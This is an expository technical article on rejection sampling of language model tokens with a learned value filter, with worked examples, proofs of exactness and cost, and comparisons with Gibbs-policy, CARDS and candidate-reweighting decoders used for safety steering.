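# Rejection sampling of language model tokens with a learned value filter: exactness, fallback rules and cost

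## Next-token sampling, value estimates and the threshold filter

Rejection sampling with a learned value filter is a method for steering a language model while it generates text. The sampler draws a candidate for the next token from the model, and a trained classifier estimates how likely the response is to end acceptably if that token is kept. If the estimate falls below a fixed threshold, the sampler discards the candidate and draws another. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to keep chat models from giving harmful answers, but it can be used with any criterion that a finished response either meets or fails.

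### Drawing a response token by token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

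To generate text, a program picks one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" comes up, the next distribution in Jurafsky and Martin's example puts 0.77 on "the". The loop goes on until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response, or until the text reaches a length limit. This is autoregressive generation, and the distribution it draws from at each position is the base policy, written π. ("Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are tokens.)

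The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that drawing token by token is equivalent to drawing a complete response from the model's distribution over responses. Changing the rule for one token therefore also changes the distribution over whole responses.

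Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a redraw would return the same token every time. A filter that works by redrawing therefore needs random sampling. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the four-word example rises from 0.44 to 0.59. When an operator samples at some temperature, π means the distribution at that temperature, before filtering.

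### The value of an unfinished response

Suppose that a judge labels each response 1 (acceptable) or 0 (not acceptable), and only once the response is finished. Einbinder and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the judge and gave it a written definition of a safe answer, so "acceptable" in their results means acceptable to that model. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of a balanced sample of 280 responses, about 91%.

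The value function V extends the label backwards to unfinished text. For a prompt x and the first t tokens y₁ … yₜ of a response, it is

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) is the probability, given x and y₁ … yₜ, that the label will be 1 if π draws all the remaining tokens.

At t = 0, V is the probability that the unmodified model answers the prompt acceptably, and once the response is complete, V equals the label. V assumes that all remaining tokens are sampled from π without a filter, so a partial response that is likely to end up unacceptable under π has a low value even if a filter would redirect it at the next token.

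V has one property on which much of the theory rests: its average over the next token, weighted by π, equals its present value. Take a position where only two tokens are possible. Token A has probability 0.7, and responses that continue with it end acceptably 90% of the time. Token B has probability 0.3, and its responses end acceptably 40% of the time. Now let the base policy finish the response 1,000 times. About 700 of the completions go through A, and 630 of those are acceptable. The other 300 go through B, and 120 of those are acceptable. That makes 750 acceptable responses out of 1,000, so the value before the draw was 0.75, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4. In general,

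V before the draw = the sum, over every possible next token, of its probability under π times V after that token.

Every completion passes through one of the possible next tokens, so the acceptable completions can be counted by adding up those that pass through each token. This makes the value a martingale, the standard model of a fair game. Individual draws move the value up or down, but under the base policy it stays the same on average.

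By rejecting B and accepting A, a threshold of 0.5 in the example raises the chance of an acceptable ending from 0.75 to 0.9. However, of the 750 responses that would have ended acceptably without the filter, 120 went through B, and the filter would have altered all of them. The false-intervention rate at this one position is therefore 16%.

The averaging property also limits how much the filter can reject. If the present value v is at least c, at least one next token passes, because if every token's value were below c, the average would be too. Passing tokens have a value of at most 1 and failing tokens a value below c, so the passing tokens must hold at least (v − c)/(1 − c) of the probability. For v = 0.75 and c = 0.5, that minimum is 0.5, and the true share in the example is 0.7. When v is only slightly above c, the guaranteed share is close to zero.

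The above concerns the true V, which nobody can compute for a real model because it sums over every possible continuation. The usual alternative, described in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), is to sample many complete responses and fit a function that predicts the final score from the unfinished text. That paper defines value more generally, as the expected score of the finished response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which predates the threshold filter, describes a "prefix scorer" trained on the final rewards of responses that the base model had generated. Einbinder and colleagues use a small three-layer network that takes the language model's internal state after each token as input and outputs a single number, the value estimate V̂. Training does not guarantee that V̂ satisfies the averaging property, and where it doesn't,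 the filter may reject every token.

### The filter as a loop

The filter keeps only the tokens whose value estimate is at least the threshold c. The total probability of these tokens is the acceptance mass, Z. Dividing each of their probabilities by Z gives the filtered policy, whose probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that in the four-word example the classifier gives "all" an estimate of 0.9, "the" 0.8, "your" 0.4 and "that" 0.2, and that c is 0.5. Then "all" and "the" pass, Z is 0.44 + 0.33 = 0.77, and the filtered policy gives "all" a probability of 0.57 and "the" 0.43. The odds between them are still four to three, as in the base policy, even though "all" has the higher estimate. Softer methods instead multiply each token's probability by an increasing function of its value, which shifts the odds between good tokens as well as between good and bad ones.

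With four words, anyone can write the filtered policy down. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and computing Z would mean scoring the text once for each of them, at every position. The loop that Einbinder and colleagues run avoids this by scoring only the tokens it happens to draw. At each position:

1. Draw a candidate token from π, given the prompt and the text so far.
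2. Compute V̂ for the text with the candidate added.
3. If V̂ is at least c, keep the token and move on to the next position.
4. If not, discard the candidate and return to step 1 with the text as it was.
5. After K candidates have failed at the same position, keep whichever of them had the highest V̂.

The response is complete when the loop keeps an end-of-response token. Step 5 is the fallback. K, the candidate budget, is 40 in the published experiments. To save computation, the program first draws a single token. If that token fails, it draws the other 39 together and takes the first that passes.

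The draws are independent, so a rejected token can come up again. In the four-word example, the loop might draw and reject "your" twice before drawing "all". Step 4 discards only the current candidate, whereas the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose can also backtrack and erase tokens it kept earlier. If the loop keeps a token without reaching step 5, that token is an exact sample from the filtered policy, which is a standard fact about rejection sampling. A token from step 5 has an estimate below c, so the filtered policy could never have produced it.

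### Reasons to filter during decoding

The usual way to change what a model says is to train it further, but this is expensive, can damage unrelated abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the goal or the base model changes. Einbinder and colleagues give these reasons for working at decoding time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. An operator can make the filter stricter or looser by changing c, without any training. A new base model still needs a new classifier, because the classifier takes one particular model's internal states as input and estimates that model's value function.

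The team's other reason for using the filter is that it leaves acceptable responses unchanged. If the first candidate token passes at every position, the loop returns exactly the text that the base policy would have produced from the same random draws. This preserves the response's tone, style and helpfulness, including qualities that no classifier measures. Methods that reweight every token cannot guarantee this, and in the team's comparison they changed every response.

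A stricter filter changes more responses. Einbinder and colleagues set c through a target α for the false-intervention rate, and a higher α permits a higher threshold. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, 83% of responses came through unchanged at α = 0.05, 44% at α = 0.45 and 13% at α = 0.85. The filter seems to have had very little effect on safety at α = 0.05, where the judge rated 83% of responses harmless, against 84% for the base model, a difference well within measurement error. At α = 0.45 the share rated harmless rose to 93.5%, but the filter changed more than half of the responses.

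Two of their examples show how a single redraw can change a response. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model and the filtered sampler begin with the same sentence, a disclaimer followed by an offer to provide some help. The base model's next word is "advice", and it goes on to discuss planning a heist, while the filtered sampler's next word is "tips", and it goes on to discuss gemstones and jewelry appraisal. In the other example, when asked how to make Molotov cocktails, the base model declines and suggests safer hobbies, which the judge labels safe. The filtered response diverges in the middle of the refusal and ends up describing what the device consists of, which the judge labels unsafe. A redraw improves the odds of a safe response, at least when V̂ is accurate, but any particular response can still be worse.

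### Measuring the change

Two distances between distributions are standard for measuring how far a sampler's output is from the base policy, or from the filtered policy it is meant to follow.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a finite vocabulary, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the token probabilities. In the four-word example, the distance between the base policy and the filtered policy is 0.23, because the event "the next word is 'your' or 'that'" has probability 0.23 under the base policy and zero under the filtered policy, and no other event has a larger difference.

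The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average, over tokens drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability for the token divided by the second's. In the same example, every surviving token is 1/0.77 times as likely under the filtered policy as under the base policy, so the divergence from the filtered policy to the base policy is ln(1/0.77), about 0.26. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the base policy sometimes produces tokens to which the filtered policy gives zero probability. Einbinder and colleagues prove that among all distributions that avoid the failing tokens, the filtered policy has the smallest KL divergence to the base policy, and in that sense changes it the least.

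These measures make three questions about the loop precise. What distribution does it sample from, for one token and for a whole response, when the scores come from V̂ instead of V? How far do a finite K and the fallback move the output away from that distribution? How much computation does the loop use on candidates that never appear in the text?

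## Why the first accepted token is an exact sample

Suppose for now that the loop has no candidate budget and keeps drawing until a token passes. Suppose also that only five tokens are possible at a given position, the threshold is 0.5, and the classifier's estimates are correct.

| Token | Probability under π | Value | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | no |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
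| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | yes |
| D | 0.07 | 0.80 | yes |
| E | 0.03 | 0.20 | no |

Only C and D pass, so the acceptance mass Z is 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22, and each draw fails with probability 0.78.

### Summing over the rejections

The loop returns C on its first draw with probability 0.15. To return C on its second draw it needs a failure followed by C, which has probability 0.78 × 0.15 = 0.117. For the third draw the probability is 0.78² × 0.15 = 0.091, and so on. The total is

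0.15 × (1 + 0.78 + 0.78² + 0.78³ + …).

The part in brackets is a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.78), or 1/0.22. The loop therefore returns C with probability 0.15/0.22 = 0.682 and D with probability 0.07/0.22 = 0.318.

The argument works for any position. If y is a passing token, the loop returns y after exactly k rejections with probability (1 − Z)ᵏ × π(y). Adding these up over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives

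probability that the loop returns y = π(y)/Z,

which is the filtered policy. The proof needs Z to be above zero, since otherwise the loop never stops.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing token by the same factor, 1/Z, so the odds between passing tokens don't change. The odds of C to D are still 15 to 7, as under the base policy, although D has the higher value. The filter raises the average value of the next token from 0.26 to 0.66. Always choosing D would raise it to 0.80 but remove all variety from this position.

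The relative odds of the passing tokens are the same after any number of rejections, because the factor (1 − Z)ᵏ is common to all of them. A token that passes on the thirtieth draw therefore has the same distribution as one that passes on the first, so a budget of K candidates distorts the choice of token only when all K fail.

Let m be the mean number of draws. The loop always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − Z it rejects the token and starts over, so m = 1 + (1 − Z)m, which gives m = 1/Z. In the example the mean is 4.55 draws, but the loop finishes within three draws 53% of the time and needs more than ten about 8% of the time.

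*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for constraints such as "the output must be valid SQL". It classes the loop as a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning its output is exact but its running time is random. The standard alternative, token masking, checks the whole vocabulary, deletes the failing tokens and renormalises. It samples from the same distribution with a fixed amount of computation.

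*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, a different method that draws a fixed number n of samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n does not preserve the odds. If the loop drew 40 tokens at the example position and kept the best, it would return D about 95% of the time.

### The smallest change that removes the failing tokens

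Many other distributions also give A, B and E zero probability. It takes only a few lines to prove that none of them is as close to π, in KL divergence, as the filtered policy. Write f for the filtered policy and let q be any distribution that puts all its probability on passing tokens. On those tokens f(y) = π(y)/Z, so

ln(q(y)/π(y)) = ln(q(y)/f(y)) + ln(1/Z).

Averaging both sides over tokens drawn from q gives

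KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖f) + ln(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the only minimum is at q = f, where the value is −ln Z.

In the example, the KL divergence of the filtered policy from π is 1.51 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A distribution that gave C and D equal probability would be 1.59 nats from π. Always choosing D would be 2.66 nats from π, which is the filtered policy's 1.51 nats plus the 1.15 nats between that rule and the filtered policy.

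This result depends on the choice of KL, which singles out the distribution that keeps the odds among the passing tokens. Total variation distance does not. The distance between f and π is 1 − Z, here 0.78, and no distribution that avoids the failing tokens can be closer to π, because π gives A, B and E a total probability of 0.78. But leaving C at 0.15 and moving all the freed probability to D also gives a distance of 0.78.

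The result also holds for complete outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a yes-or-no constraint on the finished text, the closest model that always meets the constraint is the original model conditioned on meeting it. Drawing whole texts until one meets the constraint samples from exactly that distribution. This exactness does not carry over to whole responses generated with the token-by-token filter, because that filter renormalises at every position.

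Comparing the two results, the mean number of draws is 1/Z and the distance from π is ln(1/Z), so

mean number of draws = e^(distance in nats).

Lipkin and colleagues credit this relation to work by Levy in 2008 and by Freer and others in 2010. Each extra nat multiplies the expected number of draws by 2.7. A position with Z = 0.5 needs 2 draws on average and lies 0.7 nats from π, while one with Z = 0.01 needs 100 and lies 4.6 nats away. The loop therefore needs few draws where the filter accepts most of the base policy's tokens, but many where it has to change the policy a lot.

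One way to avoid the exponential is to draw candidates from another model that is closer to the target. Kim and colleagues train such a model and then reject the outputs that break the constraint. This loses exactness, because the relative probabilities of accepted outputs are those of the trained model. They prove that the divergence from the ideal distribution to the trained model equals the remaining error in the accepted outputs plus the logarithm of the mean number of draws. Training the model closer to the ideal therefore lowers the upper bound on both terms.

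### Accepting with a probability

The filter accepts or rejects each token with certainty. A softer rule accepts token y with some probability a(y) between 0 and 1, by drawing a uniform random number and keeping y if the number falls below a(y). The proof hardly changes. One draw now produces and accepts y with probability π(y)a(y), so if S is the sum of π(y)a(y) over all tokens,

probability that the loop returns y = π(y)a(y)/S,

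and the mean number of draws is 1/S. The hard filter is the case where a(y) is 1 for passing tokens and 0 for the rest.

Halving every acceptance probability a(y) doubles the average number of draws but doesn't change the output distribution. The loop can sample from π(y)w(y), renormalised, for some positive weight w, by accepting y with probability w(y)/M, where M is at least as large as every weight. The smallest valid M requires the fewest draws on average. This is the general form of rejection sampling, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* traces to von Neumann in 1951. The usual difficulty is that M has to be known in advance. The hard filter avoids this because its largest weight is always 1.

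The number of draws equals e^(distance) only for yes-or-no rules. For a soft rule, e^(distance) is a lower limit, and the number of draws can be well above it.

### The Gibbs policy

The most common soft alternative is the Gibbs policy, g, which multiplies each token's base probability by exp(λV) and renormalises:

g(y) = π(y) × exp(λ × V after y) / G,

where G is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. At λ = 0 it is the base policy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the tokens with the highest values. Like the filter, it is the solution to an optimisation problem. Substituting the definition of g into the KL divergence shows that for any distribution q,

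λ × (average value under q) − KL(q‖π) = ln G − KL(q‖g).

The right-hand side is largest when q = g, so g is the best tradeoff between raising the average value and staying near π, where λ sets their relative weight. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* proves that this optimum is unique.

Einbinder and colleagues compare the two policies by their constraints. The filter is the closest distribution to π in which every possible token has a value of at least c, while the Gibbs policy, with λ chosen separately at each position, is the closest in which the average value is at least c. In the five-token example, an average of 0.5 requires λ of about 3.44. The resulting policy is 0.43 nats from π, compared with 1.51 for the filter, but it still chooses A, B or E 37% of the time. When the base policy's average is already above c, the Gibbs policy leaves it unchanged, while the filter still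 removes any token with a value below c.

The better choice depends on what a low value means. If a token with a value of 0.1 almost guarantees a harmful answer, an average that other tokens raise to 0.5 gives little protection. But if values express mild preferences, the filter changes the distribution a lot to avoid tokens that are only slightly worse.

Sampling exactly from g by rejection takes more draws than one would expect from its small distance from π. That distance is 0.43, and e^0.43 is only about 1.5, but with λ = 3.44 the loop needs 4.3 draws on average even when the largest value at this position is known to be 0.8. Normally the largest value is unknown and the loop has to use 1 as the upper bound, which doubles the average to 8.6 draws.

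### The acceptance rule of cascade reward sampling

Cascade reward sampling (CARDS) is a method from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. Its candidates are short segments of text, which a reward model scores. Einbinder and colleagues adapted it to single tokens, with the value estimate as the score, for use as a baseline. In that form it accepts a candidate with probability

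min{1, exp((V − τ)/β)},

where τ is a threshold that rises as the response gets longer and β is a temperature that controls how much the rule tolerates values below τ.

Li and colleagues derive the rule from the Gibbs policy with λ = 1/β. Exact rejection sampling from that policy would divide each weight exp(V/β) by the largest weight. They instead divide by a constant, exp(τ/β), and cap the acceptance probability at 1 when a candidate's weight exceeds the constant.

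The general result above gives the distribution that this rule samples from. Below τ, the acceptance probability grows exponentially with the value, exactly as in the Gibbs policy. From τ upwards, it is 1 for every token, so the odds between those tokens are the same as in the base policy. The table compares the rule with the filter and with the full Gibbs policy for β = 0.1, the setting that Einbinder and colleagues used.

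| Token | Base policy | Filter, c = 0.5 | Gibbs, λ = 10 | CARDS rule, τ = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.221 | 0.597 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.318 | 0.762 | 0.279 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Mean draws | 1 | 4.55 | 10.9 | 3.98 |

The Gibbs policy gives D more than three times the probability of C. The CARDS rule instead favors C over D by 15 to 7, and the base policy and the filter also favor C. In this example, the CARDS rule behaves much more like a leaky version of the filter than like the Gibbs policy it was meant to approximate.

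Li and colleagues write that replacing the largest weight with a constant "preserves accurate sampling from the target distribution". That is true only if the constant is at least as large as every weight. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique as quasi-rejection sampling in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. They prove that it samples from the target with its weights cut off at the constant. They also show that the total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that the target puts on items whose weights exceed the constant. Here the bound is 0.98 and the actual distance is 0.48, so the bound is correct but too loose to be much help.

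Raising the cap reduces the error but requires more draws. With τ = 0.8, the rule samples exactly from the Gibbs policy in the table and needs the 10.9 draws given there. With τ = 1, the safe choice when the largest value is unknown, it needs about 80. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses the same trade-off for whole responses, measuring the error by how much of the target's probability the cap cuts off.

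As β goes to zero, the acceptance probability of every token below τ goes to zero, while tokens at or above τ still always pass. The rule then becomes the hard filter with c = τ, as Li and colleagues note. The rule gives A, B and E a combined probability of 12% at β = 0.1 and less than 1% at β = 0.05. For any positive β, the threshold makes rewards below τ less likely but still possible, although Li and colleagues say it ensures rewards no lower than τ. Their experiments used β = 0.7, at which a segment scoring 0.7 below the threshold still passes 37% of the time.

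### Reweighting a fixed number of candidates

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* samples from its Gibbs policy directly, by scoring every token in the vocabulary. The baseline of that name in Einbinder and colleagues' experiments needs less computation. It always draws K = 40 candidates from π, gives each a weight of exp(λV̂) and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, with no rejection step.

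Selecting a token from K candidates drawn from π only approximates the Gibbs policy. With K = 1, this method returns a plain sample from π, whatever λ is. With K = 10 in the five-token example, D is missing from the candidates 48% of the time. The method therefore returns D with probability at most 0.52, while the Gibbs policy with λ = 10 gives it probability 0.76.

Candidate reweighting is inexact because its denominator differs from the Gibbs policy's. The Gibbs policy divides each weight by the average weight under π, which is fixed. Candidate reweighting divides by the average over the K candidates it drew, which is random and includes the candidate's own weight, so a rare token with a large weight inflates its own denominator. Rejection sampling avoids this problem because it accepts or rejects each candidate on its own score, regardless of the other candidates drawn.

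*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this scheme, with n for the number of candidates and with a temperature that is the inverse of the λ used here. It proves that the KL divergence from the Gibbs policy to the sampler's output is at most

ln(1 + s/K),

where s is the variance of the weights under π divided by the square of their mean. In the example with λ = 10, s is 7.6, and at K = 40 the divergence is at most 0.17 nats. The approximation is good when the weights are similar and poor when a few rare tokens carry most of the weight, as they do at a large λ.

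The paper also argues that the divergence cannot in general shrink faster than 1/K, and that it is exactly s/K when there are only two possible outputs. A small example contradicts this. Take two equally likely tokens with weights 1 and 3, so that the Gibbs policy gives the second a probability of 0.75 and s is 0.25. Enumerating every possible set of five candidates gives the second token a probability of 0.706 and a divergence of 0.0047 nats, whereas s/K is 0.05. With ten candidates, the probability is 0.730 and the divergence is 0.0011. Doubling K cut the divergence to about a quarter, which suggests a rate of 1/K². The upper bound still holds, and candidate reweighting is probably closer to the Gibbs policy than the paper implies, but it is not exact at finite K.

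### What "exact" covers

The proof applies to whichever tokens the classifier passes, even if it passes some by mistake. If the classifier wrongly gave B an estimate of 0.55, the loop would still sample exactly from the filtered policy, but that policy would cover B, C and D, and the loop would return B 53% of the time. The proof also applies to only one position at a time, with the earlier text fixed, so it does not show that a whole response is an exact sample from the base model's acceptable responses.

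The candidates must be independent draws from π, and the same acceptance rule must apply to each. Drawing the candidates in a batch is harmless if the program takes the first one that passes, as Einbinder and colleagues' implementation does. Taking the best of those that pass would shift probability towards D. Lowering the threshold after several failures would let in tokens that the original filter excludes. A loop that never redraws a rejected token can also be exact, but this proof does not cover it because its draws are not independent.

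The accepted token is an exact sample only for the settings that define π, such as temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the acceptance mass in the five-token example falls from 0.22 to 0.08, and the mean number of draws rises from 4.55 to 12.4. The share of C among accepted tokens rises from 68% to 82%. Each result is exact for its own temperature. The value function also changes with temperature because it is defined with π finishing the response, so a classifier trained on responses at one temperature estimates the wrong quantity at another.

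Top-p sampling has a more abrupt effect. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then renormalises before drawing. With p = 0.9, only A, B and C remain, and the loop returns C every time, after six draws on average. With p = 0.75, only A and B remain, neither can pass the filter, and a loop without a candidate budget would run forever. The order of the two steps also matters, because if the program filters first and then applies top-p with p = 0.75, both C and D survive.

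## What exact tokens do and do not give for whole responses

A response is a chain of token draws, and the loop makes each draw exactly from the filtered policy at that position. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the distribution over whole responses. For a response y of T tokens, all of which pass,

probability that the loop returns y = π(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where π(y) is the base policy's probability for the whole response and Z₁ to Z_T are the acceptance masses at its positions. A response with a failing token has probability zero. Here the loop still has no candidate budget, and the value function is exact.

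The loop preserves the odds between tokens but usually not between whole responses, because the product of the acceptance masses differs from one response to another. The loop multiplies a response's probability by ten at a position with Z = 0.1, and by a thousand over three such positions. It therefore over-represents the responses along which the filter removed the most probability. Lipkin and colleagues, who derive the formula for token masking, use the product of the acceptance masses to measure how much the constraint has distorted a sample.

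This happens because the loop redraws only the failing token and keeps the text before it. If it instead threw away the whole response at the first failing token and started again from the prompt, the candidates would be whole responses. The geometric series from the single-token proof would then apply to them, and every surviving response would keep its base-policy odds.

### Three distributions over responses

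Redrawing and restarting therefore sample from different distributions, and both differ from the one that most people have in mind when they ask for "the model's acceptable responses":

- The filtered distribution is what the loop samples from, with the probabilities given by the formula above.
- The restart distribution is the base policy conditioned on every token passing. It has the same possible responses as the filtered distribution, with their base-policy odds intact.
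- The acceptable-ending distribution is the base policy conditioned on the finished response being acceptable. Drawing complete responses until the judge accepts one samples from it exactly.

A two-token example shows how exact sampling of each token differs from exact sampling of whole responses. The first token is "Yes", "Well" or "No", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second token ends the response and makes it acceptable with probability 0.9 after "Yes", 0.6 after "Well" and 0.2 after "No". With c = 0.5, the filter rejects "No", so Z, the probability that a sampled token passes the filter, is 0.9 at the first position. At the second position, Z is 0.9 after "Yes" and 0.6 after "Well".

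| Acceptable response | Base policy | Filtered | Restart | Acceptable-ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", then a good ending | 0.54 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| "Well", then a good ending | 0.18 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| "No", then a good ending | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |

The filter gives "Well" too much probability. Both "Yes" and "Well" pass, so the loop samples them at their base odds of two to one. But 40% of the continuations after "Well" fail, and the loop redraws those until one ends well, whereas restarting the response would often have produced "Yes" instead.

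The restart and acceptable-ending distributions differ only because some acceptable responses, such as "No" followed by a good ending in the example, have a low value at some point. With an exact value function and a threshold above zero, the total variation distance between the two distributions is the false-intervention rate, here 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%. Einbinder and colleagues prove that for a prompt with initial value p this rate is at most c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p. The bound in the example is 35%, far above the true rate.

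The acceptable-ending distribution also has a token-by-token form. If the base policy finishes the example 1,000 times, 740 responses are acceptable on average and 540 of those begin with "Yes", so "Yes" should come first with probability 0.73. In general, the rule for the next token is

π(token) × V after the token / V before it.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on grammar-constrained decoding, proves this from Bayes' rule. It identifies the result as a case of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. The hard filter replaces the value ratio with 1/Z for every passing token, regardless of how far its value is above the threshold.

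The loop would sample from this rule if it instead accepted each candidate with probability V, because the returned token would then have probability proportional to π × V, by the result for soft acceptance. This takes 1/V draws on average, where V is now the value before the draw. Rohatgi and colleagues call this scheme action-level rejection sampling and analyse it with suitably scaled acceptance probabilities. It is exact for whole responses when V is exact, but errors in a learned estimate can build up over a long response.

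### How large the distortion can get

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample to the idea that sampling each token exactly also samples whole responses exactly. The generator writes three symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains at least one 0. A perfect verifier accepts a partial string if some continuation would make it valid. This verifier is the value filter with a threshold just above zero.

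Seven of the eight strings are valid, so conditioning gives each a probability of 1/7. The verifier accepts every token except a 1 after the prefix 11, so the acceptance mass is 1/2 after that prefix and 1 everywhere else. The formula gives 110 a probability of (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4, while the other six valid strings keep 1/8 each.

The total variation distance in this example is 0.107 and shrinks as the strings get longer. At ten symbols it is about 0.001, because the filter intervenes on only one string in 512. So the counterexample proves that the distributions differ but gives little information about the size of the difference in general.

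A different rule has the opposite behaviour. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers three-bit strings that must contain exactly one 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, token-by-token filtering gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings 1/4 each, whereas conditioning on the rule gives each string 1/3. With twenty bits, the string that begins with 1 still gets 1/2 instead of 1/20, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.74. The filter allows either bit first, so each keeps its probability of 1/2, even though only one valid string begins with 1 and nineteen begin with 0.

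*Attention Meets Reachability* states the condition behind these examples. At a given position, masking gives the same distribution as conditioning only if all allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid ending. If these chances differ, the KL divergence from the masked distribution to the conditional one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest.

For a plain validity mask, that ratio has no upper limit. Lipkin and colleagues give an example with two-letter strings, of which only "aa" and "ba" are valid. The model starts with "a" 90% of the time but then almost always writes "b", so "aa" has a base probability of 0.009. It starts with "b" 10% of the time and then almost always writes "a", so "ba" has a base probability of 0.099. Masking returns "aa" 90% of the time, whereas conditioning the model on a valid string would return it 8.3% of the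 time.

A value filter with a substantial threshold suffers less from this problem. The value after "a" is 0.01 and after "b" 0.99, so a filter with c = 0.5 rejects "a" and always returns "ba". That is also wrong, but only by 8.3 percentage points. More generally, the tokens that pass have values between c and 1. If the comparison covers only those tokens, the bound from *Attention Meets Reachability* becomes ln(1/c) per position, which is 0.69 nats at c = 0.5. Raising the threshold tightens this bound but excludes more acceptable responses. The bound also applies to each position separately, so small distortions can add up over several hundred tokens.

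### Why not reject whole responses?

Rejecting complete responses avoids the distortion but can take too many generator calls to be practical. Botta and colleagues compare the two methods on a task where only one string of D binary symbols is valid and the generator is uniform. Each complete attempt takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2ᴰ, so whole-string rejection needs D × 2ᴰ calls on average. Tokenwise rejection with a perfect verifier needs an average of two draws per position, or 2D calls, and causes no distortion here because only one string is valid. For D = 20, whole-string rejection averages about 21 million calls and tokenwise rejection averages 40.

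Rohatgi and colleagues express the same contrast using probability ratios. The computation needed for whole-response rejection grows with the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any complete response. For their token-level sampler with an exact value function, it grows with the response length times the largest such factor for any single token. If conditioning doubles the probability of one token at every position in a response of n tokens, the token-level factor is 2 and the whole-response factor is 2^n.

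The gap is this large only when acceptable responses are rare. On HH-RLHF, the base policy answered acceptably 84% of the time on average. For a prompt with that rate, drawing whole responses until the judge accepts one takes 1.2 attempts on average and samples exactly from the acceptable-ending distribution. This requires a judge at deployment, and the user sees no text until the judge accepts the full response. On prompts where nearly every response is unacceptable, whole-response rejection may take hundreds of attempts.

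### What the filter guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove two results about the filtered policy that hold for whole responses despite the distortion. Both assume that V is exact and that at least one token passes at every position the filter can reach.

Write Vᶠ for the probability of an acceptable ending when the filtered policy, instead of the base policy, draws the remaining tokens. The first result is that Vᶠ is at least V for every partial response that the filter can produce. The proof works backwards from the end:

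1. Once the response is complete, no tokens remain, so Vᶠ and V both equal the label.
2. Suppose that the claim holds after the next token. Vᶠ now is the average of Vᶠ after the next token, with the filtered policy choosing that token. By the supposition, this is at least the average of V after the next token, under the same policy.
3. The filtered policy averages V over the passing tokens only. Removing the tokens with the lowest values cannot lower an average, so this is at least the average over all tokens under π.
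4. By the averaging property, that average is V now. The claim therefore holds one position earlier, and repeating the argument carries it back to the prompt.

At the prompt, the filter's expected acceptability is therefore at least the base policy's, which is 0.74 in the two-token example.

The second result is a lower bound of c on the chance of an acceptable ending after each accepted token. This holds because every token that the filter accepts has V of at least c, and Vᶠ is at least V.

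Under the same assumptions of exact values, unlimited draws and a limit on length, every filtered response is acceptable, which is a much stronger result. In the two-token example, this is why the filtered column of the table sums to one. The value after the final token is the label itself, 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero rejects a final token that would make the response unacceptable. By the averaging property, after any accepted token that does not end the response, at least one next token also passes the filter. The filter in Einbinder and colleagues' experiments still produced some unacceptable responses, which must be due to errors in the learned estimate, the limit of 40 candidates, or inconsistency in the judge.

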